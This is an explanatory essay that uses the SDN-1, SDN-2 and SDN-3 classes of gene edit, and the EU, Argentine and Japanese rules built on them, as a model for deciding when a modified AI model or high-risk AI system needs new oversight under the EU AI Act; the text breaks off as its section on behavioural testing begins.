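# The gene-editing classes SDN-1, SDN-2 and SDN-3 as a model for deciding when a modified AI model needs new oversight

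## The three classes of gene edit and the question they raise about AI

SDN-1, SDN-2 and SDN-3 are classes of gene edit. SDN stands for site-directed nuclease, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair changes the sequence there. Biologists and regulators use the classes to sort edits, mostly in crops, by what the scientist put into the cell and how much DNA changed. Several countries exempt the classes with smaller changes from their laws on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), so the class of an edit can determine whether a new plant variety needs authorisation as a GMO.

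Regulators of plants and other products must decide how much a product they have already assessed, or that people have long used safely, can change before it needs a new assessment. Assessing every alteration would cost a great deal and rarely find a problem, but if regulators assessed none, a harmful product could reach the market because the original was harmless. Regulators of artificial intelligence face the same problem when a company takes an existing AI model and trains it further for its own purposes.

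### Cutting and repair

DNA is a double strand built from four chemical letters, or bases, called A, C, G and T. Each base pairs with one on the opposite strand, so biologists measure DNA's length in base pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA, often thousands of base pairs long, that typically carries the instructions for one protein.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food-chain risks, described editing in three steps: binding, cutting and repair. According to EFSA's *Scientific opinion addressing the safety assessment of plants* (2012), one part of the nuclease attaches to a particular DNA sequence and another part cuts the DNA. In a zinc-finger nuclease, an early type, each "finger" recognises three base pairs, so a row of three to six recognises nine to eighteen. CRISPR-Cas9, a later and much more popular tool, finds its target with a piece of guide RNA that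 matches the sequence to be cut.

The enzyme finds a sequence rather than a location, so it may also cut a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, causing what biologists call off-target effects. *Recommendations for the Assessment of Potential Environmental Effects of Genome-Editing Applications* therefore suggests "sequence-directed nuclease" as the more accurate name.

The cut goes through both strands. Such a double-strand break is dangerous to a cell, which has two ways of mending it:

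- Non-homologous end-joining sticks the loose ends back together with no pattern to copy from. Letters sometimes go missing or slip in at the join.
- Homologous recombination copies from another piece of DNA that closely resembles the region around the break. The cell normally uses its own second copy of the chromosome, but a scientist can supply a different piece.

Plant cells outside the reproductive line mostly repair cut DNA by end-joining, so it is hard to get them to copy in a supplied sequence instead. Cutting the DNA at the target makes insertion there much more likely. Without a nuclease, EFSA noted, only about one inserted gene lands at the intended place for every 100,000 that land at random. In one tobacco experiment that used zinc-finger nucleases, more than 10% of the cells that took up the new gene had it at the target.

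It matters little which nuclease makes the cut. The *Meeting report of the OECD conference on “Genome Editing”* (Friedrichs, Takasu and colleagues, 2019) records that the biologist Fyodor Urnov told the 2018 conference that the biological outcomes are always the same.

### The three classes

In SDN-1 the scientist supplies the nuclease and no template. The cell rejoins the cut ends, usually with a change to one or a few base pairs, or a short deletion or insertion. Any inserted letters come from the plant's own genome. The scientist chooses where the cut is made but not what change results, and so has to pick out the useful plants afterwards. Larger changes are also possible. A broken end can join an unrelated part of the genome, and Urnov listed deletions of more than 100 base pairs among the uses of end-joining.

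SDN-2 adds a repair template that matches the target sequence except for the change the scientist wants. When the cell copies from the template by homologous recombination, the plant acquires that change, generally of one or a few base pairs. The template is often short, but the definition that EFSA quotes allows for one of a few thousand base pairs, nearly all of which match what the plant already has.

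SDN-3 inserts a long sequence at the cut, up to several thousand base pairs. The sequence can come from any species. It may be a gene from the plant's own relatives or a transgene, meaning genetic material from a species with which the plant cannot be crossed. Scientists usually flank it with sequences that match either side of the break, so that recombination inserts it, though end-joining can also insert it. The DNA that goes into the cell can therefore be as long in SDN-2 as in SDN-3, but in SDN-3 more of it is new to that spot.

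An invented potato gene, TAN1, illustrates the contrast. It produces an enzyme that turns sliced potato brown, and the nuclease cuts the gene just after the letters CAG.

| Class | Supplied with the nuclease | Usual repair route | TAN1 around the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | GCT TAC CAG GTC AAA |
| SDN-1 | Nothing | End-joining | GCT TAC CAG TCA AA… |
| SDN-2 | Template with one altered letter | Recombination | GCT TAC CGG GTC AAA |
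| SDN-3 | A gene of 1,800 base pairs | Recombination or end-joining | GCT TAC CAG [1,800 new base pairs] GTC AAA |

Cells read a gene in groups of three letters. The SDN-1 edit removes one G, so the cell misreads every group after the cut and most likely makes no working enzyme, which leaves the potato pale. Another plant from the same batch might have lost four letters or gained one. The SDN-2 edit swaps a single building block of the enzyme, which might slow the enzyme, stop it or make no difference. The SDN-3 edit interrupts TAN1 and also gives the potato a new protein, such as one that lets it survive a herbicide. EFSA describes a similar experiment in maize, which placed a gene for herbicide tolerance inside a gene involved in making phytate, a compound that stores phosphorus in seeds.

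### Where the labels came from

The classes arose because, by the 2000s, breeders had methods that did not clearly fit either the EU's definition of a GMO or its exclusion for mutagenesis. The definition dates from 1990 and covers organisms whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The exclusion covers plants produced by mutagenesis, the old practice of causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals, but only if the breeder used no "recombinant nucleic acid molecules", roughly DNA or RNA spliced together in a laboratory.

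In October 2007, at the request of national authorities, the European Commission set up a New Techniques Working Group to examine eight of these methods. *New plant breeding techniques* (Lusser, Parisi and colleagues, 2011), a study from the Commission's research centre, lists them. They range from grafting onto genetically modified roots to synthetic genomics, and include three variants of the zinc-finger nuclease technique, ZFN-1, ZFN-2 and ZFN-3, which are the same as the later SDN classes except in name. EFSA quotes the definitions from the group's final report of December 2011.

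ACRE's *New techniques used in plant breeding*, advice to British ministers from the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, reports that the group agreed about only one of the three classes, holding that ZFN-3 produces GMOs. The group split on ZFN-1 and ZFN-2. A majority wanted to exclude the resulting plants from GMO law because other forms of mutagenesis can produce the same changes. A minority objected that the process had used recombinant molecules, so the plants failed the condition for exclusion. ACRE sided with the majority. A scientist can deliver the nuclease either as a protein or as genetic instructions for making it, so ACRE thought that under the minority's reading the law would cover one plant but not an identical one.

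In 2012, with the Commission's agreement, EFSA widened the term ZFN-3 to SDN-3 and relabelled the other two classes to match. The Commission had asked about ZFN-3 alone, but other nucleases could by then make the same edits. The new labels did not need changing to cover CRISPR-Cas9, which emerged the same year. Many countries now sort edits by these classes or similar tiers, according to *Genome editing around the globe*.

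### Limits of the classification

An SDN class describes how someone made an edit and, loosely, how large it is, but not what trait results. A one-letter change can switch off an important gene, and an inserted gene of 2,000 base pairs may code for a protein that people have eaten for centuries.

In *Applicability of the EFSA Opinion on site‐directed nucleases type 3*, EFSA experts Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues (2020) identified no new hazards specific to SDN-1 or SDN-2 edits as compared with SDN-3 or conventional breeding. How much evidence they would want about a given plant depended on whether the same version of the gene, and the same trait, already existed in a variety that people grow or eat. If so, specific data on the edited gene might be unnecessary. Critics of light regulation start from the fact that nucleases let breeders alter genomes in ways that are extremely difficult or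 impossible by conventional means, as *The Generic Risks and the Potential of SDN-1 Applications in Crop Plants* points out. Both can be right, because each mutation may be of a familiar kind even if no one could have put it where it is by conventional breeding.

The label also applies to each edit, not to the whole plant. Ten SDN-1 edits in one potato are still SDN-1 edits. If the DNA that encodes the nuclease stays in the genome, Naegeli and colleagues would assess the plant as transgenic with regard to that DNA, however small the edit is.

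The border between SDN-2 and SDN-3 is unclear. *Enabling Trade in Gene-Edited Produce in Asia and Australasia* reports general agreement on what SDN-1 and SDN-3 mean but several readings of SDN-2. Some people limit SDN-2 to changes of a few DNA letters. Others include replacing a whole gene variant with another from the breeders' gene pool, which is all the genetic material that conventional breeding could bring into the plant. The original definitions don't set a number of base pairs at which an edit moves from SDN-2 to SDN-3.

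Newer tools fit the classes even less well. Base editing chemically converts one DNA letter into another without a double-strand break or a template. Prime editing cuts only one strand and carries its template inside the guide RNA, as *Genome Editing for Cystic Fibrosis* explains. Judged by its ingredients, base editing is closest to SDN-1 because it uses no template, but its result, a small change that the scientist specified in advance, fits SDN-2. Naegeli and colleagues went by the result and treated both methods as comparable to SDN-2. That is reasonable, but it sets aside the mechanism on which the classes are based. Avoiding a double-strand break also doesn't by itself make an edit safe. *Beyond Precision* notes that, in medicine, base editors can also alter neighbouring letters and make off-target changes.

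### Technique, outcome and extent

Regulators can attach new duties to an altered product in three ways, and gene editing has an example of each.

- **Technique test.** The method decides. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants from mutagenesis methods without a long safety record fall under GMO law, as Tachikawa and Matsuo (2023) recount in *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food*.
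- **Outcome test.** What the change produced decides. Argentina's biosafety committee checks whether a new combination of genetic material remains in the final plant.
- **Extent test.** The amount of change decides. Germany's biosafety commission does not regard an SDN-2 template as recombinant DNA, on the ground that it differs from the plant's own sequence by fewer than 20 base pairs, according to *Regulatory hurdles for genome editing*.

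The SDN classes mix two of these, technique and extent. SDN-1 differs from SDN-2 in technique, because the scientist supplies no template. SDN-2 differs from SDN-3 mostly in extent. A test based on technique is hard to enforce. The laboratory experts whom Lusser and colleagues consulted concluded that nobody could identify a ZFN-1 or ZFN-2 edit as the work of a nuclease, since the same mutation can arise naturally or through conventional breeding. A regulator who cares about the method therefore has to rely on what the developer discloses.

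### The AI terms

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's performance on many examples. An AI system is a product that combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface, standing instructions, filters and links to databases. Thousands of systems can use the same model.

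The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A high-risk system is a complete product for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, or for a safety function, and it must pass a conformity assessment. The term "substantial modification" applies only to high-risk systems, while for general-purpose models the European Commission asks whether there was a "significant change".

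Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further, usually on far less data than the original training used. A company can also change how a system behaves without changing the weights, for instance by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a new tool.

The amount of training a model has had is usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth as much.

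The provider of a model or system carries the AI Act's main duties for it. A downstream modifier alters a general-purpose model that someone else first developed. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model on job applications and sells, under its own name, a product that ranks candidates. The original company is the provider of the model it released. The software firm is a downstream modifier and also the provider of a high-risk AI system. Whether it is also the provider of a new general-purpose model depends on where the law draws the line between an altered model and a new one.

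## What Argentina, Japan and the EU decided about edited organisms

Governments have already decided when an edited crop needs new oversight, though their rules differ. A potato with one DNA letter missing from one gene is a GMO in the EU today. Argentina would normally treat it as an ordinary potato, and Japan would allow its sale after the developer gave the authorities some information. Under a new EU rule, the potato could count as equivalent to a conventional one from July 2028.

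### The EU court: a new method has no safety record

In 2015 a French farmers' union and eight associations asked France's highest administrative court to end the country's blanket exemption for mutagenesis. They also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by mutagenesis. The government replied that the new mutations resembled spontaneous ones, that breeders could remove the unintended ones by crossing plants, and that any danger came from how farmers grew the crop. The court referred the legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

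In case C-528/16, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that all plants produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, because radiation, chemicals and nucleases alter DNA in ways that do not occur naturally (*Judgment of the Court*, 2018). The EU's main GMO law, Directive 2001/18, exempts mutagenesis, but the court interpreted the exemption strictly, as covering only methods with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. This excludes methods that were mostly developed after the directive was adopted in 2001.

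The judges took a precautionary approach because the risks of the new methods had not been established with certainty and might resemble those of transgenic plants. Directly altering a plant's DNA can have the same effect as inserting a foreign gene, and the new methods produce new varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than random mutagenesis does. Living organisms reproduce and cross borders, so a mistaken release may be irreversible. Exempting every kind of mutagenesis would therefore defeat the purpose of a law that requires an assessment before release.

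The size of the edit doesn't matter in this argument. A one-letter deletion needs the same kind of authorisation as a gene from a bacterium. This seems to make more sense if one compares the methods rather than the plants, since in 2018 breeders had decades of experience with irradiated crops and almost none with CRISPR. The point about speed doesn't depend on any single edit being dangerous either. If each new variety carries a small chance of harm, a method that produces many more varieties will produce more harm. But an argument from inexperience weakens as experience grows, and the court didn't say how long a safety record has to be.

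### Argentina: what remains in the final product

Argentina had adopted a different test three years earlier, in Resolution 173/2015. A developer describes the product to the national biosafety committee, which decides case by case whether it contains a new combination of genetic material. In practice, that means introduced DNA that has become a permanent part of the genome. If the developer used a transgene during development, for instance to make the nuclease, the committee asks for evidence that the product no longer contains it. SDN-1 plants normally pass, as do many SDN-2 plants, but plants with a transgene do not. A 2021 resolution replaced the original but kept the test.

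The best argument for this approach is that it treats identical plants identically. The phrase "new combination of genetic material" closely follows the Cartagena Protocol, the international agreement on trade in living modified organisms, so the Argentine officials could say they were applying an accepted definition to new cases. A developer can also ask about a plant that exists only as a design, and the committee has 60 days to reply. This lets a small firm find out whether it faces the cost of a GMO authorisation before it spends much on the project.

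There is some evidence that small firms responded. In an analysis they called preliminary, Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020, *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*) compared the products reviewed in four years of consultations with the GMOs that Argentina had approved. Small and medium-sized companies and public research institutions led most of the edited products, which also covered a wider range of traits and species and seemed to move faster from laboratory to market. However, a favourable answer at a consultation comes much earlier in development than a GMO approval, and some of the edited products may never reach a field.

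Argentina judges an edited plant by the outcome of the edit, but only by which DNA the plant contains. An edit that raised the level of a natural toxin in a potato would add no new combination of genetic material, so the potato would not be a GMO. The committee can still alert other authorities if a product outside GMO law seems to pose a plausible risk.

### Japan: inserted DNA, with notification

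Japan reached its position in 2019, largely by interpreting an existing definition. Its law implementing the Cartagena Protocol covers organisms containing DNA or RNA processed outside a cell. An SDN-1 edit leaves no such material once the nuclease and any gene for it are gone, so the edited plant or animal falls outside the law. The government still asks the developer for information before release, including what changed, how the developer knows that no foreign DNA remains, and how the organism might affect wild species.

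Japan's environmental rules, however, treat an SDN-2 plant as a living modified organism, even if only one DNA letter differs, because the plant has copied in a template prepared outside the cell. The food rules are somewhat looser. A product with one or a few altered letters can go through on notification, as long as no foreign gene remains.

The first edited food to go through Japan's notification process was the Sicilian Rouge High GABA tomato. Sanatech Seed, a company that grew out of research at the University of Tsukuba, notified the government of it in December 2020 and began selling it in 2021. GABA is a compound that tomatoes make naturally and that some studies link to lower blood pressure. The researchers used CRISPR-Cas9 to shorten an enzyme that makes GABA, removing the part that normally limits its activity. The fruit contains roughly four to five times as much GABA as an ordinary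 tomato.

Supporters of the Japanese policy can point out that the tomato contains nothing a chance mutation could not have produced, and that the authorities knew about it before it went on sale. Notification also gives the authorities a record to consult if a problem appears. The policy's weakness is its treatment of SDN-2. Under the environmental rules, two identical plants may be classified differently, with only one counting as a living modified organism, which is open to the same objection ACRE raised in Britain.

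### The EU's new limits

In 2021 the European Commission concluded that EU GMO law no longer suited plants like these, partly because laboratories often can't tell an edit from a natural mutation. The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) in 2026. According to the Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then the 2018 ruling still applies, and edited plants need authorisation, tracing and labelling as GMOs.

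The EU regulation covers plants altered with new genomic techniques (NGTs) using only targeted mutations or genetic material from the breeders' gene pool. Category 1 NGT plants are exempt from GMO law. Category 2 NGT plants stay under it, but authorities can adapt the risk assessment to the plant. Transgenic plants fall outside the regulation and remain fully subject to GMO law.

To enter category 1, a plant has to meet these conditions from Annex I:

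- A targeted mutation may substitute or insert up to 20 nucleotides (DNA letters), or delete any number.
- Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such mutations. Changes in introns, which a cell cuts out before it makes the protein, and in regulatory sequences, which control how active a gene is, do not count towards the three.
- A breeder may insert a continuous sequence of any length from the gene pool, or swap one in. Turning round or moving a continuous piece of the plant's own DNA is also possible. None of these changes may interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
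- The plant may have no more than 20 modifications of all these kinds "per monoploid genome".

The regulation does not define "monoploid". In biology it means having a single set of chromosomes, and according to the preamble, the limit should be proportionate to the number of genome copies in the plant. On that reading, a diploid plant such as maize, with two copies, may have up to 40 modifications, and bread wheat, which is hexaploid and has six copies, may have up to 120.

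The number of wheat genes a breeder could switch off with 120 changes will depend on how officials count them. Wheat typically has three versions of a gene, each on a pair of chromosomes, so switching the gene off completely takes six changes. A breeder could switch off 20 genes if officials count each copy separately, or 40 if they count the same edit on both chromosomes of a pair as one change. Annex I doesn't specify which method applies. The Commission expects to adopt a more detailed act on the verification procedure in early 2028.

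Annex II also excludes a plant from category 1 if its developer intended the edits to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* reports that Parliament asked for these exclusions. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. Since the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", also according to the preamble, lawmakers were using the new rules to keep a trait they disliked under supervision, not responding to a difference between edited and conventional plants.

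TAN1, the invented potato gene for browning, shows how these rules cut across the SDN classes.

| Edit to the potato | Status from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| TAN1 loses one letter (SDN-1) | Category 1 |
| One letter of TAN1 changes (SDN-2) | Category 1 |
| A gene of 1,800 base pairs from a crossable wild potato, placed between genes (SDN-3) | Category 1 |
| The same wild-potato gene, placed inside TAN1 (SDN-3) | Category 2, unless the gene pool already has that combination |
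| A bacterial gene, placed anywhere (SDN-3) | Ordinary GMO law |
| Any of the first three, if meant to give herbicide tolerance | Category 2 |

Three SDN-3 edits of the same length can be regulated in three different ways, depending on where the DNA came from and what it interrupts. Length matters only for a sequence from outside the gene pool, such as one a scientist has designed, where the limit is 20 letters.

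A plant can enter category 1 without a risk assessment. A breeder who plans a field trial sends the sequence data and a declaration about the intended traits to a national authority, which has 30 working days to check them. Other countries and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if nobody does, the authority decides within ten working days. A breeder who goes straight to market sends the request to EFSA instead, and the Commission decides. The seed must carry the label "NGT-1", and organic farmers may not use it, but food from the plant needs no GMO label.

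Category 1 status passes to offspring. If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants by conventional means, the offspring stay in category 1 without a new verification, even if the combined edits exceed the limit. Any further editing, however small, requires a new verification.

Other laws still apply to category 1 plants. Food from these plants counts as a novel food and needs a risk assessment if its composition differs significantly in a way that affects its nutritional value. The Japanese tomato's small edit could meet the Annex I criteria, but its raised GABA might still require an assessment by EFSA.

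### The dispute over the criteria

The European Commission argues that its limits match changes that already occur in breeding and in nature. Its staff reviewed 90 studies for the *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023). They found deletions of hundreds of thousands of DNA letters in conventionally bred plants, so they set no limit on their length. Insertions of more random sequence were usually shorter than ten letters, though some reached about fifty.

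They chose a limit of 20 letters partly because a sequence shorter than roughly 19 to 21 letters may already exist elsewhere in a crop's genome by chance. There are about a billion possible sequences of 15 letters, and bread wheat's genome has some 16 billion positions, so a random 15-letter sequence will probably appear in it somewhere. With 20 letters there are about a trillion possibilities, so a random sequence probably won't appear. The limit is therefore at the permissive end of what this argument supports.

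The Commission's paper also says that the analysis "was not meant to assess the effects" of the changes. Critics have focused on this omission. ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, observed in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023) that edits can change a plant's biological functions, that the criteria don't account for this, and that health and environmental risks can't be ruled out. It also noted that the proposal compared edited plants with conventional ones without defining a conventional plant.

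Mundorf, Simon and Engelhard (2025), staff at the German Federal Agency for Nature Conservation (BfN), argued in *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants* that the Commission's limits confuse the chance of some mutations occurring with the chance of a particular set occurring. Some mutations will certainly appear in every generation, just as some numbers come up in every lottery draw, but the chance that one plant will acquire a particular set of 20 is about the same as that of holding the winning ticket, or less. They give the example of a tag of 18 DNA letters that researchers inserted in a rice gene by prime editing. The tag adds six copies of the same amino acid to the end of a protein, which conventional breeding would practically never do, yet it fits under the limit of 20 letters. The campaign group Testbiotech publicised the work in *Neither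 scientifically justified nor suitable to adequately address potential risks* (2025).

By then EFSA had answered ANSES in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024). It agreed that the size of a change does not indicate its consequences, and added that the same is true of mutations from conventional breeding. It wrote that the criteria "are not meant to define levels of risk". The criteria only identify plants whose changes match, in type and number, those in plants that nobody assesses as GMOs. EFSA also cited its earlier finding of no additional hazards and called the draft's limit of 20 changes per plant conservative, because a maize plant picks up 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations in every generation.

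This is a fair answer to ANSES, because a rule that sorts plants by their resemblance to conventionally bred ones doesn't have to measure harm. But the whole scheme then depends on the assumption that whatever breeding could produce is safe enough to skip a GMO assessment. The answer also doesn't refute most of the BfN argument, since counting how many mutations occur doesn't show that breeders could obtain a chosen combination of them.

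The final text is stricter in some ways and looser in others than the draft these experts were discussing. Mundorf and colleagues had warned that a scientist could line up 20 insertions of 20 letters each, separated by single original letters, and so write 400 chosen letters into one gene, enough for about 140 of a protein's building blocks. The new cap of three mutations per coding sequence cuts this to 60 letters, or about 20 building blocks. But the cap doesn't apply to regulatory sequences, where even minor insertions and deletions are often enough to alter a gene's activity considerably, as Koller (2025) points out in *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding*.

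ANSES had asked for limits based on the size of each plant's genome, and some plant scientists thought the draft too strict for large genomes. Lawmakers instead based the total limit on the number of genome copies, which raised it from 20 changes to 40 for maize and 120 for wheat. EFSA had used the word "conservative" for 20 changes, and that judgment doesn't automatically apply to 120. The Commission's survey found that viable plants produced by conventional mutagenesis typically had 30 to 100 mutations, although plants with several genome copies tended to have more.

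Judging by the number of mutations alone, low-gluten wheat could now qualify as equivalent to a conventional plant under the increased limit. The Commission's paper cited this wheat as something that conventional breeding had failed to achieve, because it takes so many specific mutations, and said that the limit of 20 would keep such complex plants out of category 1. In *Low-gluten, nontransgenic wheat engineered with CRISPR/Cas9* (2018), Sánchez-León and colleagues reported mutations in up to 35 genes in a single line. That exceeds the draft's limit but is well within the final one, even if each gene counts twice.

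The Commission can revise Annex I, but only in response to new evidence about which changes occur in nature or through conventional breeding. It would also have to show that the plants remain comparable in potential risk. Discovering that some kind of small edit was harmful would not by itself justify tightening the limits. Authorities would instead have to act against the product under general food and seed law.

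## Three ways to decide when a modified AI model is new

The EU's limits for plants are based on the number of DNA letters and mutations. The European Commission also chose a numerical limit for general-purpose AI models, based on the amount of computation used for the change. The AI Act's test for high-risk AI systems has no numerical limit and depends on whether a change affects the system's compliance or purpose. Researchers working for the Commission have suggested another option, testing how the model behaves before and after the change.

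### Share of compute

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models, have further duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

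Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

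Take a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens, perhaps a few tens of thousands of job applications, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the limit. The modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the limit.

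If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without. This is usually stricter than the limit based on the original compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model has no systemic risk, the substitute limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which a modifier would reach by training on about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to find out the original figure.

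The Commission's main argument for the one-third rule is proportionality. If every fine-tune created a new model, thousands of small firms would take on duties designed for companies that train models from scratch. The rule is also predictable, since a firm can work out its position from a few numbers before it starts training, without any tests. But the result isn't final, because the guidelines aren't legally binding, the Commission still expects to look at individual cases, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

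The main objection is that changes below the limit can go undocumented. The original company's documents describe the model before the change, and the modifier has no duty as a provider to describe what it did. Another company that builds a product on the fine-tuned version may never learn what data went into it or which safeguards the fine-tuning weakened.

The proportionality argument is also weaker here than it first appears, because a modifier who crosses the limit only has to document the modification, including any new training data, not the whole model. For a fine-tune on 10 million tokens, that might take a few pages. The Commission could have asked everyone who modifies a model for this documentation and kept the heavier duties for large modifications.

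Small changes by different firms can also add up. Suppose four firms modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. Together they use more compute than the original developer did, but if officials apply the rule to each firm separately, none of them becomes a provider.

The Commission treats any further training by or for the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, which began with the first large training run. However much training the provider adds, it doesn't take on a separate set of duties, but it must keep the model's documentation up to date. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens must therefore be documented if the original provider does it, but not if a customer does. This is convenient for enforcement, because the provider already has documents to update. But it makes the record depend on who changed the model, which doesn't affect how the changed model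 behaves.

### Compliance and purpose

A high-risk AI system counts as new after a "substantial modification", which has four elements under Article 3(23):

- Someone changes an AI system, whether or not the model's weights change.
- The change comes after the provider has put the system on the EU market or supplied it for its first use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
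- The change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The requirements cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The word "affects" could mean that the change makes the system stop complying, or only that the change is relevant to compliance. The second reading makes more sense, because often nobody can know whether a system still complies until someone assesses it again. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, supports this reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

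The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. A provider who describes the purpose broadly leaves more room for later changes but has more to assess at the start.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user simply keeps using the system. If someone other than the provider made the change, Article 25 makes that party the new provider. The original provider then has no further duties as provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, where relevant. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk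 one.

The same article covers a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system not classified as high-risk. A firm could connect a general-purpose chatbot to a batch of CVs and prompt it for a ranked shortlist. This could make the firm the provider of a high-risk AI system even if it did no training and so used zero compute as a share of the original model's.

### Changes foreseen in the first assessment

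The exemption for foreseen changes lets a provider get planned changes approved along with the system itself. For systems that keep learning while in use, Article 43(4) adds that the provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Without such an exemption, a system that updated itself every night might need a new assessment after each update.

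Providers can predict that they will retrain a model much more easily than they can predict what the retraining will do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. A provider can still commit to a procedure, such as testing each retrained version and releasing it only if its error rates for men and women stay within stated limits. The exemption seems reasonable for such a plan, but much less so when the provider says only that it will retrain the model from time to time.

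In June 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, explored the unclear cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE then describes four smaller changes without deciding whether they are substantial modifications.

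| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | The assessment covered entry-level shop jobs | The system still ranks outside applicants |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The new data are of the same kind as the old |
| The retailer adjusts how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied an interface for these settings |
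| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer version | Predictive accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for upgrades |

The first change seems most likely to be substantial, although it involves no technical work. The context of use is part of the intended purpose, and a vendor who tested the system on applications from shop assistants doesn't know how well it ranks accountants. Whether the other three changes are substantial depends mainly on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. If two retailers made the same change to similar products, only one might need a new assessment, because its vendor had planned less thoroughly.

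A foreseen change to one AI system can also cause problems in another, unchanged system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to detect patients who deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds according to the first one's risk scores. The first vendor retrains its system on a larger group of patients, as it had said it would, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the second vendor tested its alarms with the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well and patients may be less safe, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

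CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria for when a change affects compliance, along with lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. EU guidance on medical devices already does this for software, with examples and a flowchart. CERRE would generally exempt routine updates, so that providers don't put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Small updates could still add up to a substantial modification without being reviewed, so it suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for this. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, and they would benefit from a lenient approach to updates. The periodic check goes against that interest, although CERRE adds that the Commission should weigh it against the extra work for companies.

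The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety laws, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

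Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission had not yet issued them when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. Until it does, providers are writing their first assessments without knowing how specifically they have to describe a planned change.

### Measured behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues examined when a modified general-purpose model behaves differently enough to count as new. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the views in it are their own. Judging a model by its behaviour is an outcome test, and they describe two ways to carry it out.

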